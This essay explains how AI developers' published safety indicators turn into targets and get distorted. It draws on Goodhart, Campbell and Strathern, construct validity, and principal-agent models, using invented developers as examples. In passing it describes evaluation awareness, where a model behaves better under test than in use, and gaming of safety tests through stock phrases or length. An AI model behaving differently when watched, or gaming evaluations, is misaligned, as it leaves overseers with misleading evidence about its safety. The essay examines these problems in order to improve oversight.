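# Using safety indicators without turning them into targets in AI developer reporting

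## What safety indicators are and how they become targets

Companies that develop AI models publish scores on tests for dangerous abilities, lists of the risks they look for, and accounts of the safeguards they have built. Regulators, journalists and customers cannot watch the safety work itself, so they use these records as evidence of how much a developer does about safety, and of whether it does more than its rivals or more than it did last year. A safety indicator is a quantity or fact that somebody records and uses in this way. Once a figure affects a company's reputation, income or legal position, the company has a reason to improve the figure, and it can often do that without improving safety. Economists and social scientists described this problem in other fields in the 1970s.

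### An invented case

Suppose a developer, A, announces that 12% of its computing power last year went to safety research. Computing power is expensive, and whatever goes to safety can't be used for other work, so the share seems a fair sign of the company's priorities. Two rivals then publish their own figures, 9% for B and 15% for C, and a newspaper prints a table with C at the top. A's board asks why the company came second. Someone in the finance team points out that the accounts list the testing of new models before release under product development, when it could just as well count as safety. The next year A counts it as safety and reports 19%. Nobody has lied about the figure, but A may have done the same safety research as the year before.

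The 12% is an indicator, a recorded quantity that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. The newspaper's readers want to know about A's safety effort, meaning the resources and activities that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its AI systems. Safety effort is different from how safe those systems are, since a company can spend heavily on safety and still release a dangerous model, or spend next to nothing because its models are too weak to do much damage. The newspaper's table makes an ordinal comparison, which gives only the order (C more than A, A more than B), not the size of the differences.

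The indicator became a target at some point between the announcement and the board meeting. Here, a target is any indicator whose value brings reward or penalty to the party it measures, which is broader than the everyday sense of a number someone has promised to reach. Governments often create targets on purpose. Bevan and Hood (2006) describe how Tony Blair's government in Britain attached a set of performance targets to its system for controlling public spending. Nobody set such a target for A, and A never promised 19%, but a table in a newspaper was enough to turn the indicator into a target.

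### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Most people would call what happened to A's figure an example of "Goodhart's law", the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people are rewarded for moving it. This is a modern summary of statements by three people who were writing about three different things, and the statements do not all predict the same outcome for A.

Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it, so they began to steer by some measure of the quantity of money in the economy. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart noticed that whichever measure a country chose soon lost its relationship with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the same period. It is an unsigned blog post written in the first person as Goodhart, and it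 looks like a copy of an encyclopedia entry. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973 and 1974 could be expected to weaken many economic relationships, it notes, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had targeted. They had chosen those measures because the relationship had looked so stable.

Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. He said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. He did not intend this as a serious theory. He told a writer for a Radix UK blog post that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of academic articles. The post describes the evidence behind the line as limited.

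An indicator can stop working once it becomes a target, even if nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict the number of weddings in June and, more loosely, the number of births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, the correlation would disappear, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Steele compares Goodhart's law with a critique that the economist Robert Lucas published at about the same time. Lucas also argued that relationships observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, but he added that forecasters could account for this by including the likely reactions of the people affected. Lucas's version is more useful for choosing a safety indicator, because it suggests predicting how developers will react to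 the indicator.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, described this problem in government statistics. In a 1974 seminar paper, he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the figure, and the more likely the figure is to "distort and corrupt" the very activities that it was supposed to track. His example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes that the police solve) shows that these are separate effects. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could delay recording a complaint until they had solved it, which would make the rate less accurate but leave policing much the same. Campbell also cited research by Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which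 Skolnick believed the burglar had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made the outcomes less just.

A's accountants did only the milder of these things when they moved some testing from one heading to another, which distorted the record of the safety research but not the research. A's managers could also have raised the published share, which shows only work that needs a lot of computing power, by moving researchers onto that work from work that needs little, such as studying how staff might misuse a model. The indicator would then have damaged the safety research as well as the record of it. Campbell took this sort of evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal", although people sometimes cite his law as if he had measured it.

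The most quoted version of the law comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on the spread of audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern was restating Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, which had already turned Goodhart's remark into the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, records that Strathern wrote the sentence about examination performance. She complained that the more everybody expects a good class of degree, the less the degree helps anyone tell one student from another. The mark no longer ranks the students, even though they may all have learned a great deal.

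Goodhart wrote about a correlation that fails when an authority tries to use it for control, and Campbell wrote about damage that grows with the importance of the decisions based on a number. Strathern's maxim drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", leaving a measure either good or ruined. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably had the idea first. Writers on AI continue to stretch the term. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco credit Goodhart with observing that people who know how others assess them start to optimise for the metric. That is a fair description of A's board, but Goodhart's 1975 sentence doesn't mention people doing this.

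Campbell's wording is probably the best guide for safety reporting. If the damage to an indicator grows with its use, the people who design a reporting scheme can limit that damage by deciding how much depends on each figure. The maxim, read literally, leaves them only the choice of whether to measure.

### What developers publish, and who reads it

Most of the material comes in four kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. In a risk report, the developer assesses its models at a particular date and argues how much danger remains with its safeguards in place. In a survey, an outside group sends the same questions to several companies and publishes or grades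 their answers.

These documents provide different kinds of indicators. System cards contain many test scores. Frameworks consist mostly of promises, so one can record whether a promise exists, how precise it is and, later, whether the company kept it. Risk reports contain judgements, which are hard to turn into numbers. Surveys can reveal facts that a company might never have volunteered, such as how many people work on safety.

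In every case the developer reports on itself. Campbell thought the police could get away with delaying their records because nobody else kept a record of complaints. Similarly, only the company keeps accounts of its computing power, so a reader who doubts A's 19% has nothing to compare it with.

Developers also choose what to leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report results on tests of what it calls responsible AI, which includes areas such as safety, fairness and privacy. It also covers the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and computing resources were among the major gaps in disclosure. A real company that announced its safety share would therefore be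 publishing a kind of figure that the industry tends to withhold, and any table of such shares would omit every developer that didn't publish one. The index is also an indicator, and its averages need the same care as A's percentages. An average can fall because companies disclose less, because the index covers different companies, or because its questions get harder.

The readers want different things. Gasser and colleagues write that regulators look for definite thresholds, policymakers for indicators they can interpret, the public for clear judgements, and organisations that buy AI tools for ratings they can compare. Other readers include investors, who may check a risk report for signs of a coming lawsuit or a delayed product, and employees and job applicants, some of whom care a lot about whether the company takes safety seriously. Index makers condense the reports into a grade, which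 reaches many people who will never open a system card.

Each of these readers can reward or punish a developer. A customer can take a contract elsewhere, a good engineer can resign, and a regulator can open an investigation. In some places the law now requires developers to publish part of this material and penalizes omissions. Other readers give the developer no reason to touch up its results, such as an engineer at another company who reads a system card to learn how to run a test. The same number can be harmless evidence for one reader and a target because of another. Since the developer has to publish a single version for both, it will write with the readers who can reward or punish it in mind.

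### Two questions

Can an indicator stay informative once a developer has published it? When is it valid to say that one developer does more on safety than another, or more than it did last year?

Campbell compares Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Officials guarded the voting process with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anybody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. Both sets of figures were public, but more depended on the votes, which suggests that publication alone need not spoil an indicator. The difficulty for A is that a company cannot stop newspapers from putting a number it publishes into a table.

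Campbell's paper contains a partial exception to his own law, the American cost-of-living index. He listed it among the statistics that had come to be used for public decisions, but wrote that it seemed relatively immune to distortion. He did not explain why, and urged others to study how such systems are set up. One visible difference from the clearance rate is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the index, while the police compiled the figures that others used to judge them.

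Gasser and colleagues are more pessimistic. They hold that every metric becomes less informative under enough pressure, and that AI worsens the problem because both the company and the model can adapt. They point to evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better under test than in use would make a score misleading even if nobody at the company intended this. Still, they consider measurement unstable rather than useless. They therefore disagree with a more hopeful reader of Campbell largely about how much pressure a given indicator can take, and for how long, before it stops being informative.

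An inflated figure can still rank a company correctly against a rival while misrepresenting how the company has changed since the previous year. In its second year, A reported 19%. Suppose that B, which kept to a narrow definition, reported 10%, and that 7 of A's 19 points came from the testing it had moved under the safety heading. On the old definition, A's share would be 12%. A would still devote a larger share than B, although its lead would be 2 points rather than 9. But A's share would not have grown, because it was also 12% the year before.

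Each reported figure is the true value on some common definition plus some amount of inflation. Two reported figures are in the same order as their true values as long as the higher figure's extra inflation is smaller than the gap between the reports. The reported figures for A and B are 9 points apart and A's extra inflation is 7 points, so the order is correct. With 10 points of extra inflation, it would have flipped. Rankings can therefore stay correct despite a fair amount of distortion, which is one reason to prefer them to claims about size. They still depend on what is measured, though. If B owns four times as much computing power as A, then B's 10% is a far larger amount than A's 12%, so B ranks higher by quantity even though A ranks higher by share.

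Anyone who has to choose, report or rank such figures therefore has to decide first what "effort" means, since A leads on one meaning and B on another. The next step is to predict how a company would try to change the measure, before anything depends on it. After those two steps, it becomes useful to choose between records of what developers put in (computing power, staff, money, publications) and records of what comes out (test results, counts of incidents). Once the measures are chosen, one can work out which rankings of developers the figures support, and which statements about a single developer's progress remain valid when its definitions have changed. The standard report comes next, because its format should include the details needed for those comparisons. The last decision is who sees the figures, who checks them and what depends on them. It can require returning to the prediction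 about gaming and redoing the later steps, because a measure that worked well when only researchers read it may work quite differently once a licence or a bonus depends on it.

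## Deciding what "safety effort" means before measuring it

A reader who saw C above A in the newspaper's table could have concluded that C does more about safety, that C does enough about the risks its models pose, or that C's models are safer. None of these follows from the others. Suppose C is a small company whose only model summarises documents, while A sells a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and A spends ten times as much on safety as C. A does more about safety, but C may well do enough while A doesn't, and C's model is probably safer.

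Judging whether a company does enough requires an estimate of the risk and a view about how much risk is acceptable, and records of the company's work contain neither. A company could double its safety effort in a year and still fall further behind if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. How safe a model is also depends on what it can do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help with weapon design, although OpenAI presumably did far more safety work on GPT-5.

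### From money to prevented harm

Safety work runs from inputs through activities and outputs to results. Suppose A worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It sets aside two million dollars and hires twelve outside biologists. The money and the biologists' time are inputs. The biologists then spend three weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of the model, which is an activity. They write a report on nine ways around the model's safeguards, and A's engineers build a filter that blocks all nine. The report and the filter are outputs. The result, if all goes well, is that fewer people get help with a weapon after the release than would have without the filter.

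The work can fail at any point. The biologists may spend most of the three weeks waiting for access, nobody may act on their report, or the filter may stop the nine known tricks and miss a tenth. Even a good score on a test of the filter wouldn't establish how much it reduces harm. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

Inputs are easy to count but are weak evidence about harm. People care about results, but A can't count the weapons that its filter prevented, and if nobody makes a weapon, that may be because nobody tried. Safety effort, in the sense of resources and activities, covers inputs and activities but not outputs or results. Outputs are useful as evidence that the activities took place and achieved something. Results, which a company can influence but not control, are evidence of how safe the systems are.

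### Seven tests for one indicator

Safety effort is a construct, an abstract thing that indicators represent because nobody can observe it directly. An indicator's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct people say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates poor construct validity with models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. A study the paper cites, by Obermeyer and colleagues, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

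Jacobs and Wallach describe seven tests of construct validity, drawn from political science, education and psychology. Suppose the indicator is the number of days outside testers have access to a model before release. Developer A reports 30 days, developer B reports 10, and someone wants to conclude that A puts more effort into safety.

The figure first has to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. It is hard to believe his teaching changed that much. A's 30 days could become 22 if a different clerk left out weekends, so the companies need a common rule for counting.

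Face validity requires only that the figures look plausible, and these do. Thirty days looks like more effort than ten, and a company that gives outsiders no access looks worse than a company with either figure. The test is subjective, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a "sniff test" that needs other evidence to support it.

The indicator does worst on content validity, which requires a measure to capture the whole construct and nothing else. Days of external testing leave out the company's own testing, its research, its protection of the model against theft and its monitoring after release. A company could work hard on all of these and report zero days. The count also includes time without effort, such as a week testers spend waiting for passwords. It also wrongly weights all days equally, even though some involve one tester and others fifty, and easy problems are more likely to be found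 on the first day than on the sixtieth.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Safety effort has no such measure, so the indicator can't pass this test at present. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false comfort, so comparing the indicator with the length of the system card's safety chapter could mislead. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. It would probably agree with other tools that treat arrests as crimes, because they share the same mistake. Days of testing and pages of text might likewise agree only because big launches have more of both.

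Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a measure should not track things it isn't meant to measure. A's launch may have slipped by three weeks because its servers arrived late, and the count would have risen simply because testers kept their access. If more dangerous models take longer to test, the count also partly measures risk. The indicator probably fails this requirement, although companies could reduce the problem by reporting why their launch dates moved.

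A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the construct that isn't already part of the measure. If days of testing reflect safety effort, outsiders should find fewer serious holes in the safeguards of longer-tested models in the three months after release. But companies may test their most dangerous models longest, and attackers may try hardest to break those models, so longer testing could be associated with more holes found. A fair check would compare models with similar abilities, but there may be too few of those each year for a clear result.

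Hypothesis validity is similar, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the border between the two isn't always clear. A measure has it if the figures support interesting hypotheses about the construct, for example that companies cut safety work when a rival is about to launch. Days of external testing could meet this standard, because testing just before release is an obvious thing to cut when a deadline is close. But the figure would also fall if the company had done its testing earlier.

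Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. School districts that judged teachers by their pupils' test scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test, and some schools manipulated the scores. If a regulator required 30 days of external testing, a company could start the 30 days early by handing over an unfinished version, or delay an update that fixed a safety problem until the 30 days had passed. The validity of the count therefore depends partly on how people use it.

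Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. As a measure of safety effort, the number of days of external testing fails on content validity, probably fails on discriminant validity, and leaves several other validity tests unresolved. It is a much better measure of how long outsiders could examine a model before its release, because that measure doesn't need to cover theft or monitoring. Narrowing the claim is often easier than repairing the indicator.

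### Does one cause move all the indicators?

The obvious repair is to add more indicators. How they should relate to one another depends on whether the construct causes them or consists of them. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) explains the difference with two health questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, which is called a reflective construct because its severity is supposed to cause the answers to all nine. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Health-related quality of life is called a formative construct here because these indicators make it up. A person can lose mobility without becoming anxious, and their quality of life still falls because mobility is part of it.

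In symbols, a reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \xi + \delta_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the construct, $x_i$ is an indicator, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the construct moves that indicator, and $\delta_i$ is everything else that affects it, including error. A formative model with three indicators has a single equation, with the construct on the left:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \gamma_3 x_3 + \zeta$$

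The weights $\gamma$ fix how much each indicator contributes to the construct $\eta$, and $\zeta$ covers whatever the listed indicators leave out.

The direction of cause between a construct and its indicators affects how easily gaming can be detected. *Formative and Reflective Models*, a note on a website about test theory, points out that directly changing one indicator of a reflective construct shouldn't change the construct. For example, holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room, and checking a second thermometer would reveal the manipulation. Formative indicators offer no such check because they need not agree with one another. If developer A reports that it tripled its security spending while its testing stayed flat, the testing figures can't show whether A did more security work or reclassified other expenses as security.

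Safety effort is the work a company does, so a reflective model, which treats the parts as effects of a single cause, doesn't fit it well. If A stops protecting its models against theft and carries on with everything else, its effort has fallen, whatever its leaders believe. With a fixed budget, more of one part can even mean less of another, because A may have to take engineers away from testing to strengthen security. A reflective model describes commitment to safety fairly well, because a company whose leaders care about safety will hire more researchers, test for longer and guard its models better.

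Statistics alone can't settle which type of construct safety effort is. Large companies do more of most things, so their indicators would rise together even if no single cause connected them. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against inferring the type of construct from correlations and suggests asking what would happen if an indicator were left out. Leaving out one of three thermometers makes the estimate of a room's temperature less precise, but it still measures temperature. Removing security from safety effort changes the construct itself. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote Bollen and Lennox's rule that, for formative constructs, "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

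Suppose an index gives company A 8 points for external testing, 2 for security and 5 for research, and gives company B 4, 9 and 5. If it makes sense to add these points, B leads by 18 to 15. The next year the index maker drops security because too few companies will disclose it, and A leads by 13 to 9 although neither company has changed. Kruasom calls it "construct drift" when changes like this build up over several decisions while the label stays the same. Index makers may be especially tempted to remove indicators that correlate poorly with the rest, which makes the index look more consistent but narrows what it measures.

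That procedure makes more sense for some abilities of AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should produce related scores if they measure the same thing. One ability could plausibly drive all of those scores. There is no similar reason to expect a developer's security budget to rise and fall with the number of research papers it publishes.

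Some methodologists reject formative measurement altogether. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, compares it to asking a manager for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. When the rating changes, nobody can tell which of the three changed, and adding up separate ratings creates the same problem. To interpret the total, readers need to know how much each part varies as well as how it is weighted. If companies' security scores run from 0 to 10 while their research scores all lie between 4 and 6, an equally weighted total will rank the companies mostly by security.

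*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) defends formative indicators and examines seven criticisms of them, including that such a construct doesn't exist apart from its indicators. Kruasom would settle the dispute case by case. If "safety effort" means something beyond the listed items, with $\zeta$ standing for the rest, a formative model is defensible. If it means only the weighted list, it should be called a composite or an index. Either way, Edwards's complaint implies that a company or an index maker should publish the parts as well as any total.

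### Writing the definition down

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge, because the things people want to measure are abstract and disputed, like democracy or ideology. It separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term, and the systematized concept is one explicit definition. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce figures, and the measurements are the figures themselves. The definition has to state whether the concept causes the things one can observe (reflective) or is defined by them (formative).

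Their example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose particular groups, such as women or people with disabilities, and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal. Then they decide who will count the patterns and how. For external testing, the definition might be "hours that people outside the company spend trying to make the release version cause serious harm, in the 90 days before launch". The instrument could be the testers' time sheets, and the measurement might be 1,400 hours.

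This lets people argue about the definition separately from the counting. Someone who has never worked on machine learning can still object that "serious harm" leaves out discrimination, or that people with disabilities should help decide what demeans them. Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the measurement instrument, which hides these choices. A's finance team did something similar when it made a bookkeeping decision about whether testing before release counts as safety, which is a question about what safety effort means.

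*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common such gaps are in language model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out obvious mismatches, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of these and coded each one for what it measured, how, and what it concluded.

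Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the subject was treated as a combination of several parts. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with any evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which start with defining the subject precisely and measuring any parts separately, and end with arguing explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

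These percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which can end up in system cards. Benchmarks measure models, which anyone with access can test again, whereas safety effort happens inside a company. The review therefore doesn't show how valid developers' indicators are, but it gives little reason to expect their definitions to be any better.

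Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are doubtful when people treat the results as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, days of external testing are a generally valid measure of how much external testing took place, but a doubtful measure of a developer's overall safety effort.

### If nobody agrees what safety is

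A sceptic could accept all of this and still say it can't work for safety effort, because people disagree about which harms matter and even a careful definition only reflects the opinion that won. If A moves thirty people from work on discrimination to work on biological weapons, some readers will think it is doing more for safety and others less. A common measure would favour one of these views while appearing neutral.

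Jacobs and Wallach describe such a dispute over fairness. Critics of COMPAS found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it answered that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both ideas of fairness were defensible, but no risk score can satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this is a disagreement about values and that people shouldn't argue it as if it were about mathematics. In some measurement traditions, a construct needs a single agreed meaning before anyone can measure it validly. Jacobs and Wallach think it is more practical to require people to state which meaning they have chosen.

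The better reply to the sceptic is to measure something narrower. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score that people commonly read as a model's safety. The paper argues that construct validity becomes tractable "one level down", where a single dataset might measure a single construct, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Narrowing isn't enough, because a dataset can be designed to measure that tendency and still fail to distinguish between models.

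Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, does this for developers' own conduct. Companies revise their safety frameworks and usually publish some account of the revision, and Zhu measures the share of material changes that this account fails to identify. A change is material if it alters, for instance, the scope of a commitment, who must carry it out or how strongly it binds the company. If $M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ the number the account doesn't mention at all and $P$ the number it identifies only in part, there are two versions of the rate:

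$$\text{strict} = \frac{S + P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Across the revisions Zhu analysed, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. People can still disagree about whether a vague announcement counts, but they can see from the two rates how much the result depends on that choice. Repeated runs of the coding mostly agreed, though less well on how fully the company had announced a change. A language model did those runs and no second person coded the changes independently, so the agreement is better evidence that the codebook is usable than that it is right.

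People don't need a theory of AI safety to accept the silent revision rate as a measure of how openly companies revise their promises. The measure is easy to agree on because it is narrow, but for the same reason a company could score perfectly on it while doing very little safety work. Combining several narrow measures into a measure of safety effort requires deciding how much each one matters. Two people could agree on how to count testers' hours and still disagree about whether an hour spent on biological weapons should count for more than an hour spent on discrimination.

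## Predicting how a measure will be distorted once something depends on it

If a regulator announces faster approval for developers who report more "hours of external testing", developers will probably start to behave differently, even if everyone accepts the regulator's definition of those hours and it doesn't change. An indicator can stop reflecting safety effort in several ways, and a regulator that knows which of them to expect can often predict the problem before publishing anything.

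### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who wants to achieve a goal but can only see a measure of it, and who selects whatever scores above a threshold. The same reasoning applies to anyone who acts on the measure, including an engineer who uses a safety ranking to choose an employer. The measure can diverge from the goal through four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, which often occur together.

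Regressional distortion can occur whenever a measure is imperfect. Suppose a foundation gives a prize to whichever of twenty developers records the most hours of safety work on its time sheets. Some staff forget to fill in their sheets, and others round up. The winner probably does work hard on safety, but it was probably also lucky with the rounding, because coming first out of twenty usually takes both. If the foundation repeats the exercise, the winner's figure will tend to fall even if the company hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form of distortion is the easiest to correct. Anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to mark down the high scores by the right amount.

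Extremal distortion happens when a measure tracks the goal within the range people have seen, but selection pushes it outside that range. Suppose outside testers find four serious flaws in a model after 10 days and seven after 20. A straight line through those two points predicts 31 flaws after 100 days, but if the model has only nine, testers will find nothing new on most of the extra days. The relationship can also change completely beyond some point. If a developer replaces its model every two months, testers who get 100 days will spend the last 40 on a version the company has already withdrawn. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal distortion as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. If a regulator had only one year of data, and every company offered testers 10 to 20 days that year, it would have no warning of the change.

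Causal distortion occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. Developers that test more have more results to write up, so a long system card is some evidence of a lot of testing. If a regulator demands at least 150 pages, the cards will get longer, but the testing may not change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility in training language models, where one model learns to score another's answers. Informative answers tend to be good and long, so the scoring model may learn to favour length. Selecting for its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

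A useful policy can also break the link between a measure and what it indicates. Suppose a law makes every developer employ at least fifty testers. Developers would test more and write longer cards, but the remaining differences in length would mostly reflect how wordy each company is. The page count would become useless as an indicator even though the law had worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which is likely to make their scores on two different tests correlate less than before.

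Adversarial distortion comes from a party that knows about the measure and has its own goals. Developer A did this when it moved its testing under the safety heading. A more harmful version is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if customers favour developers that report fixing many safety flaws before release, a developer could leave easy flaws in its early versions so that its testers have plenty to fix.

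Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less obvious adversarial case, in which the agent exploits the part of a score that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. Suppose a safety test gives credit for certain stock phrases, and a company teaches these phrases only to the model it most wants to sell. A regulator that approves the highest-scoring models because it believes they are the safest would then be choosing partly by how profitable they are to the company.

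Since only adversarial distortion requires anyone to game the measure, a misleading number is weak evidence of cheating.

### What noise and gaming do to a score

The cost of gaming to a reader is easy to calculate in a simple model. Put every developer's true effort $G$ on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of how widely developers differ, is 1. The published score $M$ is the true effort plus random noise $N$, which also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two are independent, the variance of the score is 2, and its correlation with effort is

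$$\text{corr}(G, M) = \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(G)\,\text{var}(M)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 2}} \approx 0.71$$

If effort and noise follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a developer's effort is its score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from effort:

$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\text{var}(M)}\,M = \tfrac{1}{2}M$$

A score of 2 therefore implies effort of 1. This is the correction that deals with regressional distortion.

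Now suppose that money starts to depend on the score and developers begin to game it. They do so to different degrees, unrelated to their true effort, which raises the variance of the score by 2, to 4. The correlation between score and effort falls to $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, and a score of 2 now implies effort of only 0.5, half as much as before.

Rankings are less affected. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen developers really does more is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This probability falls from 75% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

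Equal inflation would leave the order unchanged, so the damage to a ranking depends on how much the gaming varies between developers.

It is generous to assume that gaming is unrelated to effort. A company that has done little real work has more reason to inflate its figures. Suppose each developer's gaming rises by one point for every point its effort falls, and also varies for unrelated reasons with a variance of 1. The total variance of the gaming is still 2, but effort and gaming now cancel out:

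$$M = G + N + (-G + e) = N + e$$

The score contains no information about effort. So how informative a score is depends on who games it as well as on how much gaming takes place.

The model also treats very large errors as extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is huge, which is to say on the tail of the gap's distribution. Over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal under their weak Goodhart's law and harmful under their strong one. Long tails make the harmful result more likely. Suppose nineteen developers report safety shares between 5% and 20% that are roughly right, and a twentieth reports 60% because it counts every test it runs, including tests of how well its model writes code. Somebody who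 took the highest share as a sign of the most committed developer would pick the one with the least reliable figure.

### When the number covers only part of the work

In these calculations, gaming changes the score but not the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward can reduce the effort itself, even if every published figure is accurate. In their model, an agent divides his attention among several tasks, and his employer can't measure all of them. Like Jacobs and Wallach, they mention teachers judged by test scores, who may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking.

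Suppose developer A has ten safety engineers. Some test models before release, and A publishes how many do. The others monitor for misuse after release, work that nobody outside A can observe. Suppose also that the public's protection equals the number of testers multiplied by the number of monitors, since each kind of work is useless without the other.

| Reward for testing | Testers (published) | Monitors (unpublished) | Protection |
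|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Strong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The published number doubles while protection falls to nothing. An auditor who checked the number of testers would find it correct every time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is courteous or careful. The job is worthless if he ignores these qualities. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. They use this to explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

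The extreme result depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes in the agent's time. Their more general teaching example allows for partial displacement. Without noise in the measured task, the best reward per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, and the fraction is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If an hour of testing and an hour of monitoring are each worth 1, and an extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of monitoring, the best reward is 0.5. If an hour of monitoring is instead worth 3, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer should discourage testing at the margin. But if testing makes monitoring easier, perhaps because both teams use the same software, the fraction is negative and the best reward is higher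 than the value of testing alone. Noise in the measured task also shrinks the reward if the agent dislikes risk.

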